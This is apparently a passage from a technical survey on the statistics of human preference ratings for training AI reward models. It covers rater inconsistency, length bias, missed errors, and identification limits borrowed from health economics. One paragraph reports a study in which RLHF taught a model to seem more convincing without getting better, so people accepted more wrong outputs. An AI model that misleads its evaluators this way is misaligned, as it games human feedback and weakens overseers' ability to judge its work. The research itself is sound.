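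It may be reasonable to give consistent raters more influence, at least on factual questions, if they are consistent because they know the subject. They may also care more about the outcome. Jumamyradov and colleagues mention attention span and being a connoisseur as possible sources of differences in scale. But a rater who always picks the longer response is also extremely consistent, and may do so because comparing lengths is easier than reading the responses.

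### Difficult prompts get compressed rewards

Scale can also depend on the task. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, a Dutch EQ-5D-5L study, lets scale vary with the type of task and its position in the survey. For AI responses, scale may depend on the prompt, since raters can probably compare two short poems more reliably than two proofs.

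If all raters have scale μ(x) on prompt x, the log-odds of A over B are

μ(x) × (r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Raters always compare responses to the same prompt, so a reward model can fit their choices perfectly with the score μ(x)r(x, y) + b(x), where b(x) can be any number for each prompt. Checking the model's fit therefore won't reveal a problem. But if the scale μ(x) is 2 on easy prompts and 0.5 on difficult ones, the same true gap of 1 between two responses becomes a fitted gap of 2 on easy prompts and 0.5 on difficult ones.

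This does no harm when the developer only ranks answers to a single prompt, for example to pick the best of 16 samples, but it can distort comparisons across prompts. Suppose one language model beats another by 1 on easy prompts and loses by 2 on difficult ones, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. The first model is worse by 0.5 on average, but its average fitted reward is 0.5 higher. Comparing the raw scores of answers to different prompts is even less reliable, because the raters' choices contain no information about b(x).

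The compression also affects training with a KL penalty, because the effective strength of the penalty is τ/μ(x). Suppose a language model initially gives the better of two responses half the time on every prompt, and the true rewards of the two responses always differ by 1. With τ = 0.5, training on the true rewards would raise that share to 88% on every prompt. Training on the fitted rewards would raise it to 98% on easy prompts but only 73% on difficult ones.

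Some of these problems disappear if the developer fixes the average KL divergence instead of τ. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that the best policy then stays the same if every reward is multiplied by the same positive number, or if all rewards for a prompt shift by the same amount, so the arbitrary choice of a reference group would do no harm. But a scale that varies between prompts multiplies their rewards by different numbers. If the developer allows as much divergence as training on the true rewards would produce, the better response's share is still 97% on easy prompts and 71% on difficult ones, because too much of the divergence goes to the prompts that raters find easy.

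A separate length penalty causes a similar problem. If the developer subtracts 0.1 points for every 100 words, the language model can add up to 2,000 words to gain one unit of true value on an easy prompt before the penalty outweighs the reward. On a difficult prompt, it can add only 500, even though a longer explanation may be more useful there.

Smaller changes on difficult prompts can be sensible when nobody can tell which answer is better and raters are inconsistent for that reason. But raters may also struggle to compare two proofs when one is correct and the other has an error on the third page. The true gap in quality is then large, and compressing it weakens training on the prompts where raters most need help from someone who can check the proof.

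## Do people who compare AI answers behave in these ways?

Raters of AI responses often contradict their own earlier judgements, tend to favour longer responses and miss factual errors. It is less clear whether they ignore some attributes or base their choices on just one, because few studies both measure the attributes of each response and follow the same rater over many choices.

### Raters often change their minds

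The simplest test of consistency is to show a rater the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored memories about the person. Three days later, ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Preferred the same response again |
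|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

If a rater picks one response with probability p each time, they make the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 68% when p is 80%, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1.4. The same calculation puts p at 71% for slight preferences and 85% for strong ones. These estimates of p may be a little low, because participants could also answer "about the same", which counted as a failure to repeat the choice. With only ten people, the difference between slight and strong preferences could easily be due to chance. The average also doesn't show whether all ten were equally inconsistent or a few were much less consistent than the rest, which matters for scale heterogeneity.

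Raters may be steadier when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated on a five-point scale how similar two responses were. When they saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. This is a lenient test, though, because on a preference scale a one-point change could turn a slight preference into a tie.

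In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that much human feedback doesn't reflect genuine preferences. They looked for cases where the same person had rated two very similar items from 0 to 100, and called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. Their data came from PRISM, where people rate responses, and PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is.

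| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistency ratio of the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The two PRISM figures are far apart, presumably because raters who contributed many pairs were more consistent. Some of the differences in the PluriHarms figures are legitimate, since one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of the seven prompt pairs. But even for the three pairs that differed only in wording, 29% of the ratings were more than 15 points apart. One person rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

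Some inconsistency is harmless. A PRISM rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, probably because there was little to judge. If raters choose between two such greetings at random, a Bradley-Terry model correctly gives both the same score.

Inconsistency distorts results more when inconsistent raters also have different tastes from consistent ones. In PluriHarms, raters with below-median inconsistency rated harm 13.2 points higher on average. Filtering out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the labels towards permissiveness. But part of the relationship may come from the rating scale, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

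The 18.6% shows that harm labels can depend heavily on which raters a developer keeps. It doesn't show that the filtered labels are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Ratings also can't be converted directly to the logit scale. If a rater scores two responses 60 and 80 one day and 40 and 60 the next, both ratings have dropped by 20 points, but the rater would choose the same response both times.

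### Longer answers win, for unclear reasons

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to compare documents that a language model had written for 30 legal tasks when told to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. The lawyers preferred the document meant to be better in 66.9% of comparisons, but that document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons.

To separate length from quality, the researchers kept the excellent documents and generated new versions of the weaker documents that were longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs. They had chosen the excellent document in 70.3% of the matching original pairs, but in only 43.7% of the new ones.

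Yang and colleagues divide the original advantage into a part L that goes with length and a part Q that goes with everything else. They assume that being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it:

share before = 0.5 + Q + L

share after = 0.5 + Q − L

This gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q, so about 66% of the preference advantage above chance is associated with length. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 44% to 94%. It also doesn't measure bias. Yang and colleagues warn that length and quality are correlated, since a longer legal analysis may cover more edge cases. They also warn that the new documents may differ from the old ones in other ways besides length.

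Even if the new documents differed only in length, the result wouldn't show that any lawyer had ignored quality. These win rates would arise if the lawyers decided 27% of comparisons on length alone and chose the excellent document in 60% of the others. The same rates would arise if every lawyer weighed both quality and length in every comparison, with quality adding about 0.30 to the log-odds and being longer adding about 0.56. An association with length is therefore not evidence of attribute non-attendance or lexicographic choice.

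The size of the length difference mattered little. In the original comparisons, the higher-quality document won 64.0% of the time when the lengths differed by up to 337 words, and 65.7% when they differed by 962 words or more. This resembles the step that appears when a minority of raters always picks the longer response. But the same pattern would appear if every lawyer gave a fixed bonus to whichever document looked longer, or if the extra words in very long documents weren't useful.

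Length also helps an answer win votes on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a mixed logit to 115,396 of these votes from 2024 and 2025. The logit included each response's factual accuracy, scored from 0 to 10 by an AI judge, and 13 other features, such as length, tables and tone. It also included a separate effect for each of the 105 language models.

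For a voter with average tastes, a response that is one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical one wins 60% of the time. A response with an accuracy score of 7 wins 73% of the time against one with a score of 3, so a large enough difference in accuracy outweighs this difference in length. About 9% of voters prefer shorter responses. The model assumes that tastes for length follow a bell curve, so it could easily miss a small group who always pick the longer response.

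Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, visible features that can hide factual errors. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compared human choices in two safety datasets with a list of principles. When principles conflicted, raters implicitly put some above others, and they often opposed principles arbitrarily. Ordinary trade-offs can also produce such a priority order, so it isn't evidence of lexicographic choice.

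### Missing an error is different from ignoring accuracy

When people rate the overall quality of a text, they might give too little weight to factual accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers mark errors in 900 texts and another group rate the texts' overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

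In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write more or less assertively. They then compared crowd workers' error reports with their own careful checks of 300 examples for each type of error. The crowd workers reported too few factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive responses. The models are now old, and the raters scored responses instead of choosing between them, but the experiment is still informative because the researchers changed the tone themselves.

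Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people about 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's output was correct. Training on human feedback (RLHF) made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The false positive rate, or how often people accepted wrong outputs, rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and by 18.3% on a programming task. The study didn't compare hurried people with unhurried ones, so it doesn't show how far extra time would reduce these errors.

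These people were trying to find errors, so they may have misjudged accuracy rather than ignored it. A rater of AI responses has to work out how accurate each response is, while people taking a health survey are unlikely to misjudge the complication rate because it is printed in the table.

We can't tell the two apart from pooled choices, just as we can't tell raters who never check from raters who sometimes forget to. A rater who takes a confident tone as a sign of accuracy adds to the problem, because the fitted reward will give weight to confidence even though the rater may not value it for its own sake.

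There is also good evidence that raters care about accuracy. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) found that correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the attributes that best predicted which AI-written explanations people preferred. In the Arena votes, accuracy had the largest effect of any attribute, but voters penalized serious errors much more consistently than small ones. A response with a perfect accuracy score beats one scored 7 only 57% of the time, while a response scored 0 almost never beats one scored 7.

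### What raters read, and what they write

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, provide the closest counterpart to the eye-tracking studies in health. They blurred the text on the screen so that 300 crowd workers had to move the mouse over it to read. Each person judged ten pairs, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

On average, raters spent at least 160 milliseconds on 55% of the words in the responses. They may still have read the other 45%, since readers naturally pass quickly over words like "the". Raters seldom skipped the beginning of a response but often skipped the end, especially in the response they went on to reject.

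A rater who stops reading before a factual error can't take it into account, even if they care about accuracy. But stopping early can be sensible, because the second half of a response may not make up for a useless first half. Pairs of raters who agreed had read about the same share of the words as pairs who disagreed (58% and 57%), so there is no sign that skimming caused disagreement. Skimming could still cause shared mistakes, because two raters who both skip the last paragraph will both miss an error there.

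The mouse tracking may have changed how people read, and some participants in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down. A smaller study, *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), used eye tracking to follow the gaze of 24 people as they evaluated AI responses. It also found that participants read preferred and non-preferred responses differently.

Raters' written explanations are the closest thing to stated attendance, where people report which attributes they considered. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) ran a keyword search on the explanations raters wrote for their choices. Of these explanations, 49.4% mentioned correctness, 49.5% mentioned coherence, and 31.2% mentioned how wordy the responses were.

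Raters have no reason to mention correctness if both responses are correct, so it would be wrong to conclude that half of them ignored it. The shares also depend on how much people write. Explanations in the multilingual part of the dataset averaged 144 characters, compared with 215 overall, and mentioned every attribute less often. Instructions seem to affect the shares too. Raters of code, whose guidelines told them to check whether the code had enough comments, mentioned wordiness more often (38.0%).

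### The nearest thing to an attendance model

Nobody seems to have fitted health economists' full latent class model of non-attendance to comparisons of AI responses. Fradkin and colleagues come closest, because their model allows some voters to give accuracy a weight of exactly zero. Each voter's accuracy weight is

max(0, b + σ × η)

where η is a draw from a standard normal distribution. Anyone whose draw would make the weight negative gets a weight of zero instead. The fitted values of b and σ put 16% of voters at zero.

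That share depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, just as non-attendance rates in health surveys depend on how much the weights of attentive respondents can vary. Fradkin and colleagues compared how well several alternatives predicted 12,921 votes they set aside. In the table, a higher log-likelihood means better predictions.

| Accuracy weights | Voters who give accuracy little or no positive weight | Log-likelihood compared with the main model |
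|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | None, by assumption | −36 |
| Normal, cut off at zero (main model) | 16% at zero | 0 |
| Normal, negative weights allowed | 10% below zero | +2 |
| Three latent classes | 35% near zero | +18 |

Allowing negative weights replaces the 16% of voters who ignore accuracy with 10% who mildly prefer less accurate responses, and the model predicts about as well as before. A version with only two types of voter, those who ignore accuracy and those who all give it the same positive weight, predicts slightly worse than the main model.

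The three-class version predicts best. It puts 35% of voters near zero, 48% at about a fifth of the average weight and 17% at 5.3 times the average. If the main model's estimates of how much each error counts against a response also apply here, voters in the 48% class would choose a response scored 7 over one scored 3 only 55% of the time, while those in the 17% class would do so more than 99% of the time. Most of the overall tendency to favour accurate responses would then come from about a sixth of the voters.

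The 16% and the 35% may not be the shares of people who ignore accuracy. The model treats every vote as if it came from a different person, so its estimates of how voters differ depend on how win rates change with the responses' features, including whether they level off as the gap in accuracy grows, and on how often people reject both responses. The data could look the same if everyone ignored accuracy in 16% of their votes. The model also assumes that every voter's choices are equally noisy, so people who vote almost at random may appear to put no weight on accuracy.

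Errors by the AI judge could have a similar effect. Fradkin and colleagues had a second AI model score a sample of the responses. In 16% of the pairs where both judges scored one response as more accurate than the other, they disagreed about which one it was. When the judge wrongly marks down a response, a voter who correctly prefers it will seem not to care about accuracy.

Finally, accuracy is more relevant to some requests than others. For a poem, the judge scored internal consistency and whether the response followed the instructions. Fradkin and colleagues found that accuracy mattered less on prompts for which people preferred long, heavily formatted responses. An increase of one standard deviation in that preference multiplied the penalty for an error by 0.58.

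The better predictions are strong evidence that accuracy influences some Arena votes more than others. But they don't establish how many voters never consider accuracy, and they can't show whether those voters were saving effort or didn't care.

### Can health survey rates be carried over?

Rates of non-attendance vary across health surveys, so there is no single rate to apply to comparisons of AI answers. People also judge AI answers under different conditions from those of a health survey, and these conditions vary between projects.

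| Study | Raters | Payment | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fradkin and colleagues | Visitors to Arena | None | Answers to their own prompts, averaging 800 tokens (words or parts of words) |
| de Langis and colleagues | 300 crowd workers | $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs | Responses averaging about 135 words, with the longest items left out |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 87 crowd workers | $14 an hour | Answers to their own past questions |
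| Yang and colleagues | 51 lawyers | Some worked pro bono | Legal documents, often hundreds of words apart in length |

The biggest difference is in the task. A health survey prints each attribute in its own row, so reading about complications takes about as much effort as reading about cost. A rater of AI responses can see at a glance which one is longer but may need several minutes to check a single claim. Effort should therefore reduce attention to some attributes much more than others, with the largest effect on accuracy and almost none on length. This gap should be much wider than in a health survey, so an average rate from health surveys would probably be too low for some attributes and too high for others.

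Longer texts should make this worse, though the evidence is indirect. In the mouse-tracking study, people skipped the ends of responses that were about 135 words long, and many Arena responses are several times that length.

Pay and training could make raters rely on shortcuts either more or less. Someone paid a fixed amount per pair gains by hurrying, while an Arena voter is unpaid but may want a good answer to their own question. Experience in the subject doesn't seem to stop raters from favoring longer answers, since the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study did so despite a median of ten years in practice. They could spend up to 20 minutes on each comparison but took a median of 1.9 minutes.

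Paid raters may also work for much longer than it takes to make the dozen or so choices in a typical health survey. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that raters may move between comparing responses and labelling harmful content, and that strain from one task could affect the other. The paper proposes how to test this idea but reports no measurements, and most public evidence about strain comes from content moderation.

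The reasons for ignoring an attribute may differ as well. Raters who work for a developer usually follow instructions about what makes a response good. If they overlook accuracy when told to consider it, they are more likely to be taking a shortcut or missing an error than expressing a preference. People on Arena judge answers to their own questions, so indifference is a more plausible reason there.

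Health surveys are therefore a good source of hypotheses and methods for studying raters, but a poor source of numerical estimates. Similarly, 16% of Arena voters seem to ignore accuracy, but a developer would be wrong to assume the same rate among other raters, because paid specialists with detailed guidelines may behave very differently from anonymous visitors.

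## Can comparison data tell shortcuts, tastes and noise apart?

Votes on Arena could look the same whether 16% of voters always ignore accuracy or every voter ignores it 16% of the time. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because both explanations predict the same frequencies. Econometricians call this a failure of identification. Data identify a feature of a model, such as the share of raters who ignore accuracy, if any two versions of the model that differ in that feature predict different data. When identification fails, a developer needs another kind of data or an extra assumption to settle the question.

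### One choice from each rater

Suppose raters compare a long answer with a short one that is equally good, and a polished answer with a plain one of the same length. The table shows what three explanations of their behaviour predict. In the third, half the raters give length a weight of 2 and half a weight of −2. Raters give polish a weight of 1 unless they choose at random.

| Explanation | Long answer beats short one | Same rater repeats that choice | Polished answer beats plain one |
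|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone ignores length | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| Raters have opposed tastes in length | 50% | 79% | 73% |

If each rater compares the long and short answers only once and anonymously, the developer sees only the first column of numbers. Asking each rater again reveals the opposed tastes, but it doesn't distinguish raters who choose at random from raters who ignore length. The developer can distinguish those two groups by adding a second pair of answers that differs in another attribute.

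Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much a single anonymous choice leaves open. Code a choice of the first response as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, and let m be a rater's average over many repetitions. The average of m across raters is μ, and its variance τ measures stable disagreement. A share α of answers may also be hidden ties, where the rater has no preference but the form demands a choice. Anonymous choices reveal only μ. If the first response wins 70% of the time, μ is 0.4, and τ could be anything from 0 to 0.84 and α anything from 0 to 0.6, subject to

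τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

No statistical test can reliably distinguish two explanations that predict the same choices. Any test that chooses between them must be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

Repeated choices identify τ because it equals the covariance between a rater's two answers. For a given rater, the two answers are independent and each averages m, so their product averages m². Averaging m² over raters and subtracting μ² gives the variance of m, which is τ. In the third row of the table, m is 0.76 for half the raters and −0.76 for the rest, so τ is 0.58. τ is also twice the difference between how often two different raters disagree and how often a rater disagrees with their own earlier choice. In this row those rates are 50% and 21%, a difference of 29 percentage points.

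Hidden ties need a different remedy, which is to let raters say they have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues assume that raters who must break a tie are equally likely to pick either response. If raters instead pick the longer one, we can't distinguish ties from a taste for length in anonymous data.

The method also assumes that raters don't remember their first answer, since memory would make them look more consistent than they are. It needs many repetitions too. If 64 raters each judge the pair in the table twice, the standard error of τ is about 0.10 even when μ is known exactly. Few developers could collect that many judgments for every pair, so they would have to combine repetitions across many pairs and assume that the pairs have something in common.

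### Zero weights and small weights

Health surveys usually record who made each choice, but economists still disagree about what the choices reveal. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argue that many people whom researchers classify as ignoring an attribute actually give it a small weight. Yoo (2012) raised the same concern in *The confounding effects of consumer heterogeneity on model-based inference of attribute non-attendance*. The concern is with the equality-constrained latent class model, in which an attribute's weight is either zero or a single non-zero value shared by everyone who considers the attribute. Using this kind of model, one study that Hess and colleagues cite concluded that 90% of respondents ignored cost.

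They compared this model with two alternatives. One estimates both weights freely. If a large group really ignores an attribute, one of the estimates should end up near zero anyway. The other keeps the zero but lets the remaining weights vary continuously, so the probability of one person's choices is

Σ_s π_s ∫ [P(choice 1 | β ∘ Λ_s) × … × P(choice T | β ∘ Λ_s)] f(β) dβ

Here π_s is the share of people with attendance pattern s, Λ_s is a list of ones and zeros that switches weights on or off, ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and f is the distribution of weights.

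Both alternatives fitted better than the standard model in all three of their case studies. Most attributes got two non-zero weights when the weights were estimated freely. With continuous weights, the estimated rates of non-attendance fell substantially, in some cases to zero. Arora and colleagues later found the same pattern among Ethiopian health workers.

The opposite confusion is also possible. In a model without a zero class, people who actually ignore an attribute pull down the estimated weight for everyone else. Even the model with two free weights can miss these people if they are few, because it groups them with people who have small weights. Hess and colleagues therefore present their combined model as a way to reduce the confusion, not eliminate it.

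A weight of zero is hard to distinguish from a weight near zero because the two predict almost the same choices. A weight of 0.1 changes the probability of a choice from 50% to 52.5% when the options differ by one unit. A researcher would need about 1,500 such choices from one person to have an even chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. With 12 choices per person, the estimated share of people with a weight of zero depends heavily on the shape the researcher assumes for the distribution of the other weights.

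Hess and colleagues argue convincingly that published rates of non-attendance are often too high. But a shortcut can produce a small weight as well as a zero weight. A rater who skims for errors and notices one in twenty will seem to care only slightly about accuracy, however much it matters to them.

### Scale or correlated tastes?

A similar dispute concerns noise. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, try to model differences in scale and taste together. In one version of their model, person n gives attribute k the weight

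β_nk = σ_n β_k + ε_nk

where β_k is the average weight, σ_n is the person's scale and ε_nk is a personal deviation in taste. Scale usually follows a lognormal distribution, which keeps it positive, and the deviations follow a normal one. Without deviations, people differ only in scale. If σ_n is 1 for everyone, the model becomes an ordinary mixed logit. In another version, scale also multiplies the deviation. The general formula covers both with a parameter γ between 0 and 1:

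β_nk = σ_n β_k + [γ + (1 − γ)σ_n] ε_nk

The paper compares these models on ten surveys, with subjects from medical tests to pizza delivery. By the Bayesian information criterion, a model with scale differences beat the mixed logit with normal weights in all ten. The generalised model had the best score in seven surveys, and a model with scale differences alone had the best score in three. The generalised model also better described people who chose almost lexicographically and people who chose almost at random.

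Stephane Hess and John Rose (2012) and Hess and Kenneth Train (2017) objected that such results don't separate scale from taste. Choice probabilities depend only on the final weights β_nk, and each weight can be divided into scale and taste in many ways. Suppose one rater has weights of 2 for accuracy and 1 for polish, and another has weights of 0.5 and 1. If both have a scale of 1, the second rater cares less about accuracy. If the second rater's scale is instead 0.25, their tastes are 2 and 4, so both raters value accuracy equally and the second cares much more about polish.

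These two accounts predict every choice equally well, but a developer who wants to remove differences in scale before averaging the raters would have to choose one. The first gives average tastes of 1.25 for accuracy and 1 for polish, which makes accuracy worth 1.25 times as much as polish. The second gives 2 and 2.5, which makes it worth 0.8 times as much.

The generalised model avoids this ambiguity by assuming that scale is independent of the deviations in taste. If average scale is 1 and the deviations are also independent of each other, the covariance between the weights of attributes j and k is

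Var(σ) × β_j × β_k

One number, Var(σ), then determines how all the weights vary together. If people value both accuracy and polish on average, the formula can't represent a population in which those who care most about accuracy care least about polish. Allowing correlated deviations removes this restriction, but a positive covariance could then come from either σ or the deviations, and we can separate the two only by assuming the shapes of their distributions. In *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models*, Vij and Krueger (2017) make a similar criticism of the model's constraints on covariances.

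Fiebig and colleagues had already conceded much of this, writing that choices don't identify the size of the noise and that saying people differ in scale is equivalent to saying their weights rise and fall in proportion. They defend their model by arguing that this proportional pattern describes people better than a normal distribution does. That is a good reason to use the model for prediction, but it doesn't show that people with small weights were careless. They may have cared more about something the survey left out, which a logit model treats as noise.

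Another response is to collect more than one kind of data. In *Key Issues and Potential Solutions for Understanding Health Care Preference Heterogeneity*, Groothuis-Oudshoorn, Flynn and colleagues report on a 2017 symposium where health economists discussed the problem. Some participants thought that any careful analysis of a good survey would give broadly similar results, while others distrusted the assumption that tastes are normally distributed. They agreed that average preferences and noise are completely confounded, so no method is guaranteed to separate them correctly. A second survey can help if tastes are the same in both and only the scale changes. The participants also discussed using attitudes as a second source of data. Both approaches replace an assumption about the shape of a distribution with one about what stays the same between two measurements, which researchers can at least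 partly check.

The independence assumption also looks doubtful in health data. In the EQ-5D-5L study, people who chose more consistently tended to discount later years more heavily.

### Why pairs hide opposed tastes

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove a related result for anonymous comparisons in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of known features and that each rater has their own weights. Under these assumptions, one comparison per rater doesn't identify the distribution of weights, even with infinitely many raters. In their proof, half the raters have one set of weights and the other half have the same weights with opposite signs. Raters then split 50–50 on every pair of responses, whatever those weights are.

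A series expansion shows what is missing. If two responses differ by x in one attribute and raters' weights on it are w, the average probability of choosing the response with more of it is

1/2 + E[w]x/4 − E[w³]x³/48 + …

The even powers are absent because the sigmoid is symmetric around 50%. The average of w², which is needed to calculate the variance of the weights, therefore never appears. But if the first response competes with two identical ones that have x less of the attribute, its average probability is

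1/3 + 2E[w]x/9 + E[w²]x²/27 + …

and the average of w² does appear. In the earlier example, a long answer competing with two short ones wins 33% of the time if everyone ignores length, but 43% if half the raters have a weight of 2 and half have a weight of −2.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that, given unlimited raters, one choice from each rater among three responses is enough to identify the whole distribution of raters' weights. The result requires that the responses' features can vary in every direction around zero, that raters' weights are unrelated to the responses they see, and that the distribution does not have extremely long tails. The first condition is hard to meet with text, because accuracy, length and tone tend to change together.

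Many varied pairs from each rater can also determine that rater's weights, provided the feature differences point in enough directions. With 4,096 features, as in the LLaMA model, this takes at least 4,096 pairs from every rater, and more in practice because each choice is noisy. Health economists need only about 12 pairs per person because they study few attributes and make assumptions about how weights vary between people. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, cite the result under another author's name and state that rankings of three or more responses are necessary, which is true only when each rater provides too few pairs.

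The impossibility result is also limited in scope, because its proof reverses all of a rater's tastes at once. In the earlier example, 60% of raters give accuracy a weight of 2 and 40% ignore it. If two answers differ only in accuracy, the win rates would be the same if 80% of raters had a weight of 2 and 20% had a weight of −2, because two raters with opposite weights have the same average win rate as two who choose at random. But if everyone also gives polish a weight of 1, an answer that is one unit better on both attributes wins 86.4% of the time in the first population and 81.6% in the second. Pairs can therefore reveal opposed tastes on one attribute if they also differ on another that everyone values. This only works if the noise is logistic and equally large for all raters.

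Offering three options instead of two had a modest benefit in the paper's test. The researchers simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each user made one choice. Switching from pairs to triples raised the trained models' accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposites and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, but lowered it from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third personality. Models trained on large datasets with known personalities reached 71% to 77%.

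*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the raters, no method that minimises an average loss can consistently estimate how much the reward gap between two responses varies from person to person.

### Which responses appeal to the same people?

Instead of weights on features, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study how the values of whole responses vary together. They assume that the utilities of n responses follow a joint normal distribution with means μ_i and covariances Σ_ij. Then

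P(i over j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(Σ_ii + Σ_jj − 2Σ_ij))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each pair provides one number, the ratio of a gap in means to the spread of a difference. After fixing the arbitrary zero point and unit, and ignoring any variation that affects all responses equally, the model still has n − 2 more unknowns than there are pairs. With three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances therefore fit the pairwise choices. If all the means are equal, every pair splits 50–50 and the choices contain no information about the covariances at all.

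Choices among three responses do contain information about how the responses' utilities are correlated. Suppose two formal answers and a casual one have the same average utility and the same variance. If their utilities are independent, each is the favourite a third of the time. If the formal answers' utilities instead have a correlation of 0.9, and the casual answer's utility is independent of both, the casual answer wins 45% of the time, because the formal answers tend to have high utility on the same occasions and split the wins.

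The proof that triples are sufficient is geometric. Only differences in utility matter, so the utilities of three responses can be plotted as a point on a plane. Three lines through a single point divide this plane into six slices, one for each possible ranking. The researchers stretch the plane until the cloud of utilities is round. The pairwise probabilities then give the distance of each line from the centre of the cloud, and the probabilities of the rankings give the angles between the lines. Together these determine the means and covariances for the three responses, up to a common unit. The spread of the difference in utility between two responses must be the same in every triple that contains both, which puts all the triples on the same scale.

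But the guarantee requires a number of three-way choices that grows roughly with n², and every pair must appear together many times. The required number also includes a factor of γ^(−24), where γ is a lower bound on the probability of every ranking of three responses. For γ = 0.1, that factor is 10²⁴. This is a worst-case bound, so fewer choices may be enough in practice. However, each response usually appears only once or twice in a reward model's training data, so developers would have to assume that responses with similar features also have similar covariances.

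In simulations with equal means and strong correlations, a model trained on triples predicted 79% of a user's choices from their ranking of other items, while one trained on pairs did no better than chance. On real data about films, jokes and sushi, the model trained on triples beat the same model trained on pairs but was rarely much better than a plain logit. For people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi, accuracy was 68% with triples, 65% with pairs and 66% with the plain logit. Average popularity seems to explain most of the predictable choices in these datasets.

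If each rater makes only one choice, triples are no better than pairs at showing whether the variation is between people or within them.

### Two absolute questions

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, want a reward model to show which responses are divisive. Their model gives each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, and assumes that

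P(A over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

As with Bradley-Terry scores, pairwise choices can't determine the zero point of r or the unit that r and s share. This alone doesn't prevent a developer from learning which response is more divisive, because changing the unit scales every s by the same factor. But if two responses split the raters 50–50, that comparison provides no information about either s, and most responses appear in too few other comparisons for the developer to estimate s from those.

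The proposed remedy is to ask two absolute questions about each response, for example whether it is acceptable and whether it is excellent. If a response counts as acceptable above a threshold τ₁ and as excellent above a higher threshold τ₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the shares of yes answers, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and 84% of raters call one answer acceptable while 31% call it excellent. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −0.5, so the answer's mean and standard deviation are both 1.33. Another answer, which 98% call acceptable and 16% call excellent, has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.67. Raters would split evenly between the two in a direct comparison, and only the absolute questions show that the first is much more divisive.

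This calculation assumes that all raters use the same thresholds. If some are stricter than others, s will be inflated. The formula for comparisons also assumes that the utilities of the two responses are independent, which rules out the correlations that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study. Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better trained language models on four datasets, but they derived the absolute labels from the scores of other reward models or AI judges. Their results show that such labels help in training, but not whether people answer the two questions consistently enough for s to measure human disagreement.

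### What each kind of extra data adds

| Extra data | What it helps to separate | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Rater identifiers, with several choices each | Stable differences between raters from variation within each rater | Whether a small weight is really zero, and how to divide weights into scale and taste |
| Repeated pairs | Stable disagreement from random choice | Whether a stable habit is a taste or a shortcut |
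| Choices among three responses | Opposed tastes from indifference | Whether the variation is between raters or within them |
| Attribute ratings | Errors that raters missed from errors that they noticed but discounted | Why they discounted them |
| Response times | Choices made too quickly to have involved reading from the rest | Whether slower raters checked anything |
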